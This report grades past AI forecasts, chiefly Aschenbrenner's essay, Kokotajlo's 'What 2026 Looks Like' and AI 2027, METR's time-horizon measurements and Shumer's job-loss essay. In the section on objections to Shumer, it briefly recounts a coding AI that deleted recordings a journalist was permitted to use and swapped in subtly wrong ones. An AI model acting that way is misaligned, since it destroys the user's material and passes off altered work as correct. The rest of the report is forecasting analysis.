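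Aschenbrenner admitted that the "error bars are large". His main worry was that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

### The published gradings

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's growth rates in June 2025 and found them "roughly supported", according to a two-year scorecard posted in June 2026 by a writer called Edison. Individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Harris (2026) covered the essay's claims more broadly in *How did Leopold do?* in March of that year, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* used evidence up to May 2026.

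AI models did much of the work on both the Harris and the Edison scorecards. Edison disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and drafting, and that AI had probably generated more than 30% of the text. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose progress the scorecards assess, though the use of AI doesn't by itself make the grades wrong. Edison also drew on the two earlier evaluations, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

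| Prediction | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in infrastructure | Ahead of forecast | On track, exceeded |
| Growth in effective compute | Algorithms ahead of forecast | On track |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year | Below forecast, $60 billion at best | Behind, but not formally graded |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks broadly met, no "shocking leap" | On track |
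| Open models fall behind | Missed | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved | Open |
| Government AGI project by 2027–28 | Government response behind, deadline ahead | Open |

### Investment, power and revenue

Aschenbrenner expected worldwide AI investment to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028. Both scorecards found spending ahead of this path, and Edison called the forecast his most clearly vindicated claim. The forecast was less daring than it may sound because, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, the chipmaker AMD already expected a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which implied total spending of more than $700 billion.

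He also predicted that electricity would become scarcer than chips, and that American companies would burn natural gas despite their climate pledges. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives good evidence for both. Buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to six years. Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana with a planned capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, more than seven times the output of a large nuclear reactor.

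The evidence on AI's electricity use is weaker. In Aschenbrenner's table, AI's share of American electricity production rises from 1–2% in 2024 to 5% in 2026, which requires AI's use to grow by roughly 60% to 120% a year. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites an S&P Global figure of 22% growth in grid power for data centres in 2025. That figure cannot refute his numbers because it covers all data centres and excludes power they generate on site, but it gives his numbers little support.

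AI revenue fell short of Aschenbrenner's forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. "Very naively extrapolating" from that growth, he expected a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft to reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Harris put the best figure at $60 billion in March 2026. Even if revenue doubled every six months from there, it would have reached only about $85 billion by the end of June.

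Part of the forecast's error is arithmetic. Revenue that doubles every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 reaches $100 billion in December 2026, not mid-2026. OpenAI fell behind even that slower schedule, which required a rate of about $40 billion a year by April 2026. Edison reported roughly $25 billion for OpenAI that spring and $19–20 billion for Anthropic.

Harris said revenue was not "quite as high" as predicted, and a commenter thought that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad. Edison considered it meaningfully behind and used the separate company figures to show how far. Aschenbrenner had warned in a footnote that firms might take a long time to fit early AI tools into their work, which would hold revenue back. More boldly, he predicted that there would be $10 trillion companies by around 2025 or 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, was worth $5.2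 trillion in May 2026.

### What the models can do

In the essay's PDF, Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. On its website he wrote "many college graduates", which makes the prediction much easier to fulfill.

Aschenbrenner predicted progress on exams well. In 2024 the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts in the relevant field score about 80%. He expected the next generation or two of models to master it. By May 2026, GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 94.3%, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

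Aschenbrenner's best technical prediction was about how long a model can usefully think. In mid-2024 a model could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, or pieces of words, before answering. He thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, might teach it to plan and correct itself over thousands or even millions. Within months OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, and its competitors followed. Aschenbrenner had just left OpenAI and may have had a better idea than most people of what was coming, but he still published the prediction before the product existed.

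Performance at work is harder to grade. Edison's "on track" verdict relied on benchmark results, including GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Edison promised to change the verdict to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, the best models still could not finish most entry-level office tasks without a person fixing their work afterwards.

Harris found in March that models were using tools about as well as Aschenbrenner had forecast, but that the AI colleague he described, which could join a company like a new employee, had not yet arrived. Companies were still struggling to fit AI into their work, as Aschenbrenner had warned they might.

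Both scorecards left open the central forecast, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Harris thought the forecast had looked implausible six months earlier but had become more credible again because of rapid gains, especially in software engineering. Edison agreed that AI agents were strong at coding, but wrote in June that nobody had demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish. Edison will mark the forecast wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the start of 2028, and has asked readers to help define "meaningful".

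### Open models and China

Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to have a "much harder time competing". Until about 2022 companies had published their main methods, but the leading ones had since stopped. He thought a few American companies would pull far ahead, with an advantage equivalent to having ten or a hundred times as much computing power, unless their secrets leaked.

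Edison's "wrong" verdict depends on a broad reading of this prediction, and the condition about leaks makes it even harder to grade. Aschenbrenner also predicted that China would obtain the key breakthroughs within one or two years because security was so poor. If Chinese companies had caught up by stealing those breakthroughs, their strong open models would have supported his argument.

The gradings mostly point to other routes. Edison cites Epoch AI's view that the Chinese company DeepSeek made real advances in model design. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes that he was right that methods would spread but wrong about how, because DeepSeek relied on published papers and reverse engineering. Some commenters on the Harris evaluation put more weight on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Securing a model's files would not stop distillation, because customers receive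 the outputs.

Open models were behind in mid-2026 but still competitive. Edison cited DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, Chinese models that came close to the best closed models at a fraction of the price. One commenter objected that open models were far behind the leaders, and that investors would not be investing so much in the leading companies unless they expected closed models to keep an advantage. A company that needs the best coding model will still pay for a closed one, but a cheaper open model is good enough for many uses, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that open models would fade.

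Graders disagree most about the race with China. Harris judged that competition had intensified as predicted and that most of the specifics were right, such as China's ability to make 7-nanometre chips, a generation or more behind the best. One commenter replied that no arms race was visible. Another noted that China spent far less on AI than America did, and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be odd if it were racing to build AGI. A third doubted that the public would have seen enough evidence by now to judge the claims about espionage.

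The US government did not act as if it were in an all-out race either. Aschenbrenner praised export controls on chips and wanted much tighter security. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that the government scrapped a major rule on chip exports in May 2025, and that in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Aschenbrenner had called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", and such talks are still a long way from one.

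### The government project

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to be running an AGI effort, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

None of this had happened by December 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that a November 2025 executive order, the Genesis Mission, used the language of the Manhattan Project to promote AI in the national laboratories, but AI companies remained separate and competitive. The blog essay also treats The Project as a proposal that politicians ignored. Aschenbrenner did argue for it, but he wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", so graders should treat it as a forecast.

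Since the spring scorecards, the government has become more involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis on Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the new arrangements as licensing in practice. This fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that Washington would start taking AI seriously around 2026 or 2027, but the government is regulating private companies, whereas he forecast something close to a takeover.

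*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* suggests that his record is uneven because chip spending and algorithmic efficiency tend to follow steady trends that a forecaster can extend, while political outcomes depend on elections and on who holds office. This is plausible, though it's easier to tell which trends were steady in hindsight.

### Was it right for the right reasons?

Aschenbrenner forecast that computing power and algorithms would contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, at half an order of magnitude each per year. A later estimate suggests that algorithms contributed more. The forecast for total growth could still have been right, because errors in the two parts could offset each other.

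*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.78 powers of ten. Over four years, that comes to 3.1 powers of ten, slightly above the top of Aschenbrenner's range. Because the estimate comes from benchmark scores, it may include some gains that he would have counted as unhobbling.

The gradings offer some support. Harris found that algorithmic efficiency was ahead of the forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that progress in the main stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, slowed relative to progress in the reinforcement learning that follows. That makes it harder to add up progress the way the essay did.

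Errors in the two halves of Aschenbrenner's forecast could cancel out. His best guess was that computing power would add three powers of ten and algorithms two by the end of 2027. If algorithms instead add 3.1, computing power has to add only 1.9 to reach the same total of five. Most of the gain would then come from better methods rather than bigger computers. This rough calculation doesn't show how much computing power has actually grown, and individual companies may have followed quite different paths.

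Aschenbrenner deserves some credit for calling algorithmic progress "dramatically underrated" when most attention went to chips. His remark that algorithms and unhobbling might together supply most of the gains looks more accurate than the equal split in his calculation. But the data-centre boom supports his theory less than the scorecards imply. Companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, as he acknowledged, so heavy spending does not show that bigger training runs made the models better.

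The split also affects what to expect next. Aschenbrenner argued that if AGI did not arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off, largely because spending on computing power could not keep multiplying. If most progress comes from algorithms, a limit on spending matters less, although he expected algorithmic gains to slow too once companies had hired most of the available talent.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on algorithms even more directly, because automated researchers could improve algorithms much faster than anyone could build power stations. These researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, a bottleneck he foresaw. He guessed that they would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips as human researchers do, but he had no experiment to support the figure.

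## How accurate have "What 2026 Looks Like" and "AI 2027" been?

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It tells a year-by-year story about AI that ends in 2026. OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year after he wrote it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project and led the team that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *What 2026 Looks Like* isn't strictly an insider warning, because Kokotajlo had not yet joined an AI company when he wrote it.

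Both times, he guessed what the coming year would bring, treated the guess as if it had happened, and then guessed the year after that.

### Hits and misses in the 2021 essay

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo, and each of them judged its accuracy.

| Year in the essay | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Excitement grows, and revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | True |
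| 2024 | The US and China fight over chip restrictions | Early: it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | Nobody trains substantially bigger models | Wrong: some companies did |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | Wrong: it got worse, and new factories opened late |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate ideological camps | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models work longer before they answer | True |
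| 2025 | AI agents browse the web and run for long periods | True, but developers did not train them on games as he expected |
| 2025 | Language models play the negotiation game Diplomacy well | Early: Cicero did so in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | True, with even more users |

Kokotajlo was most accurate about the order in which the technology would develop. He expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" while working out an answer, and then to work in groups that check one another's output. He told Collier that he had asked himself what the obvious next use of each invention would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

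Kokotajlo was most wrong about politics. He expected conservatives and liberals to be using entirely separate technology by 2026, but Collier found that AI had affected public debate much less than many people feared in 2021. Kokotajlo mostly conceded this, though he also thought propaganda might be as common as he had predicted without anyone noticing, which would be hard to disprove.

Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate", but this was a favourable review of selected claims, with Kokotajlo present. "What 2026 Looks Like" gives no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score, and Kokotajlo himself said his chip predictions were too vague to grade properly. Still, the essay describes the main technical changes of the next four years, which few people were publicly predicting at the time. Some of his acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic thought in 2021 that it sounded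 about right, so part of his advantage may have come from knowing what a small group of specialists already believed.

It is less clear how much this record supports *AI 2027*. The later scenario covers a shorter period but includes many more technical changes, including AI taking over AI research. Kokotajlo told Collier that her confidence in him should rise by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

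### How the team built *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. Until early 2027, the story mostly continues existing trends. Then, in March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. AI research speeds up so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. The story's timing therefore depends heavily on when the superhuman coder arrives.

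The team used two models to estimate that date. One, called "benchmarks and gaps," starts with RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The forecaster estimates when AI will reach the top of that test, then adds time for each way real work is harder, such as larger and messier codebases.

The "time horizon extension" model relies on measurements by METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's first data, this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

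The forecaster calculates a date by choosing the horizon a superhuman coder would need, counting the doublings from the current horizon, and multiplying by the time per doubling. The model also allows for AI speeding up the research along the way. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different guesses for each input, which gives a range of dates. Each forecaster then adjusted the result for things the models left out, such as politics.

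### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a forum writer called titotal published a long criticism of these models. Mowshowitz praised it in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* for checking the mathematics and giving the forecasters a chance to respond.

Titotal's main objection concerned the shape of the growth curve. If every doubling takes equally long, growth is exponential. The team also gave a lot of weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

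time = *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10*d*. The table shows the difference this makes if the first doubling takes five months.

| Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 5 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 100 | 44 |
| 30 | 150 | 48 |
| No limit | Never | 50 |

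Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, so a starting horizon a thousand times shorter raises the number of doublings needed from 10 to 20. In the right-hand column, this delays the superhuman coder by only 11 months. The forecast hardly depends on how good AI is today, which is strange for a model meant to be based on measurements of AI. Titotal also showed that several very different curves fitted the same few data points.

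The forecasters expect the curve to bend upwards because an AI that could do every coding task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must bend at some point if superhuman coders are possible, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, so the forecast date depends on guesses about both.

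Lifland agreed to make several changes. He had already set his own median date for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. The team did find a mistake in a graph it had shared. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that time horizons in 2025 grew at 1.04 times the pace *AI 2027* predicted when measured against the corrected curve, and 0.66 times when measured against the original curve.

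The team published a new model in December 2025 and revised it again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version, they assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals.

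Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The new method avoids the infinite curve, but its result still depends mostly on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated about 4. With everything else unchanged, starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

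### A most likely year is not a median

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but his median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of it having arrived, had already moved to 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Other team members had later medians. Many readers nevertheless took the title to mean that the team expected superintelligence in 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, described *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about a 20% chance of AI moving at least that quickly.

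The most likely year often comes before the median because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of later years. In this invented example, 2027 is more likely than any other single year, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 17% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
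| 2030 or later, or never | 43% | 100% |

If the event happened in 2029, a story that placed it in 2027 would be two years early, but the forecast behind the story would have done well.

Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full, even when each step follows from the last. If a superhuman coder has a 20% chance of arriving on schedule, superintelligence then has a 40% chance of following within a year, and the rivalry with China then has a 50% chance of developing as described, the chance of all three is 4%. Even so, every other equally detailed story might be less likely. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a full story is useful anyway, because it can expose steps that don't make sense.

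For these reasons, it isn't fair to treat the scenario's pace as the pace its authors expected. If events unfold at three-quarters of the pace of a deliberately fast scenario, they will happen later than the scenario described, but the authors' actual forecasts may still be accurate.

### The gradings so far

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early review from autumn 2025, estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario. But *AI 2027* had made its predictions for mid-2025 only about four months ahead, so a one-month delay means that progress took about a quarter longer than predicted.

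By February 2026 the results were more mixed. "AI 2027" has AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. The scenario also gives OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real leaders were at most two months apart.

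In August 2026 the team estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, up from about 65% in February. Some of the rise may come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the estimate. They considered the early 2026 chapter, on automated coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, was more of a miss, because they had seen no sign of a merger. But the scenario got China's technical position roughly right. It has Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the team cited an estimate of four months.

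*AI 2027 Tracker*, posted in spring 2026, is a broader assessment by someone in Hamburg who helps companies adopt AI and has no connection with the AI 2027 team. It divided the scenario into 53 predictions and rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. AI agents gather the evidence, and the author approves each change of status.

The categories add up to 53: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. But 51% isn't a success rate, because the total includes predictions that had not yet come due. The post gives no due dates, so readers can't calculate an exact rate for those that had. The closest they can get is to compare the 14 confirmed predictions with the 4 marked as behind.

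| Method of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, ahead or on track, out of all predictions | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| The same, without those not yet testable | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Confirmed, out of confirmed and behind | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Confirmed, if every "emerging" prediction was due and had failed | 14 of 31 (45%) |

The 78% is probably too generous. The author writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, which seems inconsistent with putting only four in that category. Some of the scenario's claims were also very easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted in their own grading that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written set of rules, was already true when they published it.

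The tracker also argues that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in spring 2026. The tracker matches this to Agent-2, an AI that appears in early 2027 in "AI 2027", which makes Mythos Preview about a year early. But "AI 2027" already describes an earlier system, Agent-1, as a good hacker in late 2025, and by that measure Mythos Preview was a few months late. Finding security flaws is also itself a capability, so the example doesn't really show risks arriving before capabilities.

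### A more cautious group of forecasters

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed estimates to the original *AI 2027* timelines forecast. Six months later, FutureSearch (2025) recalled that its forecasters had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Their median was 2032. They thought difficult research problems, a focus on commercial products and government intervention would all slow the companies down.

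For most of 2025, the other forecasters moved towards that view. A year after *AI 2027* was published, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its forecast the other way, but only from 2032 to 2031. It still described a superhuman coder in March 2027 as unlikely, but called the parallels between the story and the news unnerving.

Some of those parallels are close. In the scenario, a company keeps a dangerous model from the public, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Others are looser. The scenario has "AI safety sympathizers" losing their positions inside the leading company in May 2027. The post compares this with February 2026, when the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked that decision. In both cases the government treats concern about safety as disloyalty,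 but a reader of the scenario would not have predicted the Pentagon dispute. Anyone who looks through a long story for resemblances to a year of news will find some, and the post acknowledges that it can't measure how many details were right.

### METR's measurements in November 2026

Time horizons offer a more objective comparison, and they have grown faster than the original trend. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

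That slowdown had not appeared by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about one hour in March 2025. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours.

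People who follow these measurements closely still found them hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, although it comes from different tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very rough, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

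Even this fast growth falls short of *AI 2027*. A central version of the original timelines model, set to the scenario's speed, has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80% success by the end of 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will be at roughly 35 hours by then and will need more than six further months to reach 120. The real gap is wider, because METR's 27-hour figure requires only 50% success. However, the scenario follows a company's internal models, while METR's figure covers only public ones, which could explain part of the gap.

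METR's tasks leave out a good deal of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, although the graph measures software engineering. In November, METR added some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automated researcher would need to be good at choosing which experiments to run, which is more like the judgement tasks than the coding ones.

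### The forecast returns to 2027

The forecasters' median dates have moved back and forth since the scenario came out.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 | 2031 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the milestone has changed too. The first row refers mainly to superhuman coders. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The last row uses the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That milestone is harder to reach, so the November revision is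 larger than it appears from the dates.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change to faster growth in time horizons and to new models, including Opus 4.6. The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to confidential information. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

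Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, and calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. By another measure in the same month, the real world was half a year or more behind the scenario. In August, before it knew what METR would find, the team had at least stated its preference for measures of uplift.

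The result also counted against the team's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The team took this as a sign that the model was wrong. METR's estimate may instead be too high, since a total acceleration of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

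The team also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that research at Anthropic has accelerated but not that superintelligence will quickly follow. METR studied how AI affects AI research, and many people with later forecasts already expected AI to do well there. They doubt the next step, on which METR's report has no evidence, because AI might still need data from fields where experiments are slow or answers are hard to check. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments,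 in which case AI contributed less than the team assumes.

Grading the new forecast may be difficult even after 2027. Since August 2026 the team's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically possible, but in November its members called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies slow down, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher won't show that the forecast was wrong. Without a slowdown, *AI 2027* predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027.

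## Have the predicted job losses arrived?

Aschenbrenner's writing and *AI 2027* dealt mainly with what AI would be able to do. Matt Shumer and Dario Amodei also forecast what would happen to ordinary office workers. By December 2026 the dates for some of their forecasts had passed, and the date for Shumer's best-known forecast was less than four weeks away.

### Shumer's argument

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening" within a week, and it drew tens of millions of views. Shumer wrote that he could now describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished, with no corrections needed. He said the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it as a user would and changed anything it found unsatisfactory. A couple of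 months earlier, he had still been guiding the AI and editing its work.

He then argued that the same would happen to other desk jobs, listing law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis and customer service. He wrote that the people building AI expected this to take one to five years. When factories automated, workers could retrain for office jobs, but Shumer called AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" that would also be improving at whatever office workers retrained for. His evidence from outside software was thin. It came mostly from lawyers he knew, including the managing partner of a large firm, who used AI for hours every day and compared it to having a team of associates.

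Shumer named some things that would slow AI down, such as personal trust, physical work, heavy regulation and the need for a licensed person to take legal responsibility. He thought they would delay it but not stop it.

His claim that the capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026 is hard to grade, because he didn't define massive disruption. Two other forecasts in the essay are easier to check. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do the task near perfectly in six months, or by August 2026. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* recounts that he also extended METR's time-horizon trend to predict that AI would work independently for days within a year, weeks within two years and months within three.

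Shumer's forecast that the time horizon would reach days by February 2027 came true early, at least on METR's measure. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three eight-hour working days.

### The objections

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier both work with the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can do long and complex tasks very quickly. They thought Shumer contradicted himself when he wrote that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, then described building whole apps from a few sentences, which anyone could do.

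Both statements can be true, because a few companies can decide what the models do and what they cost even if millions of people use them. Wide access also doesn't determine what happens to jobs. If anyone can make an app, more people will make apps, but fewer may pay a programmer to do it.

Chilson and Frazier objected most strongly to the tone of Shumer's essay, which opened by comparing the moment to February 2020, just before Covid spread around the world. They argued that this would frighten people and push legislators to restrict AI, and they would have preferred that he promote tax credits for on-the-job AI training. Their concern about the essay's likely effects is reasonable, but it has little bearing on whether the forecasts are right. Chilson and Frazier gave no estimate of how many jobs AI would eliminate. One of their examples could even support Shumer. A journalist saved ten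 hours of work by having ChatGPT format newsletters and edit videos. She used the time for more reporting, but an employer might have used it to cut a job.

Pavón made a better argument against the Covid comparison in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. A virus spreads whether or not institutions are ready for it, whereas companies have to buy AI, fit it into old computer systems and decide who is liable for its mistakes. The employment figures support Pavón so far. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, but ten months after Shumer's essay it was 4.0%. However, Shumer had written that the effects would take time to "ripple through the economy".

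Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, questioned Shumer's testimony in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He pointed out that Shumer gave no data on how often the AI made mistakes, and that Shumer had once promoted a model of his own whose results other people could not reproduce. Other people had more mixed experiences with AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper found Anthropic's coding tool perfect at times, but it once deleted recordings of English sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

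Marcus conceded that something had changed. A skilled programmer he knew said that people could now give the AI a description, leave it to work, and "sometimes" get the right answer back. The programmer thought this made the tools more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right. Since then, other specialists have given accounts closer to Shumer's. Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, writers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried it on every practical task they could think of and described it as a fully capable AI engineer. This is testimony from enthusiasts, but it makes Shumer's report more believable.

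Marcus's other main point was that Shumer cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they require only 50% success. This matters more when the AI's work takes longer to check. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, the AI gets it right half the time, and a person needs one hour to check the result and redoes the whole task after a failure. The person then spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, which saves three. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight and the AI saves nothing. An unreliable AI can therefore reduce the need for programmers, whose tests catch many errors quickly, but be of little use in work where mistakes take months to appear.

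This is also the main weakness in Shumer's extrapolation from software to everything else. Code can be tested automatically, but reviewing a contract properly requires knowing what the client wants from the deal, and a doctor works from an incomplete medical history. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* makes this argument and adds that nobody can forecast adoption by extrapolating from AI's capabilities, since contracts, rules and clients' doubts don't follow exponential curves.

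### What AI can do in other kinds of work

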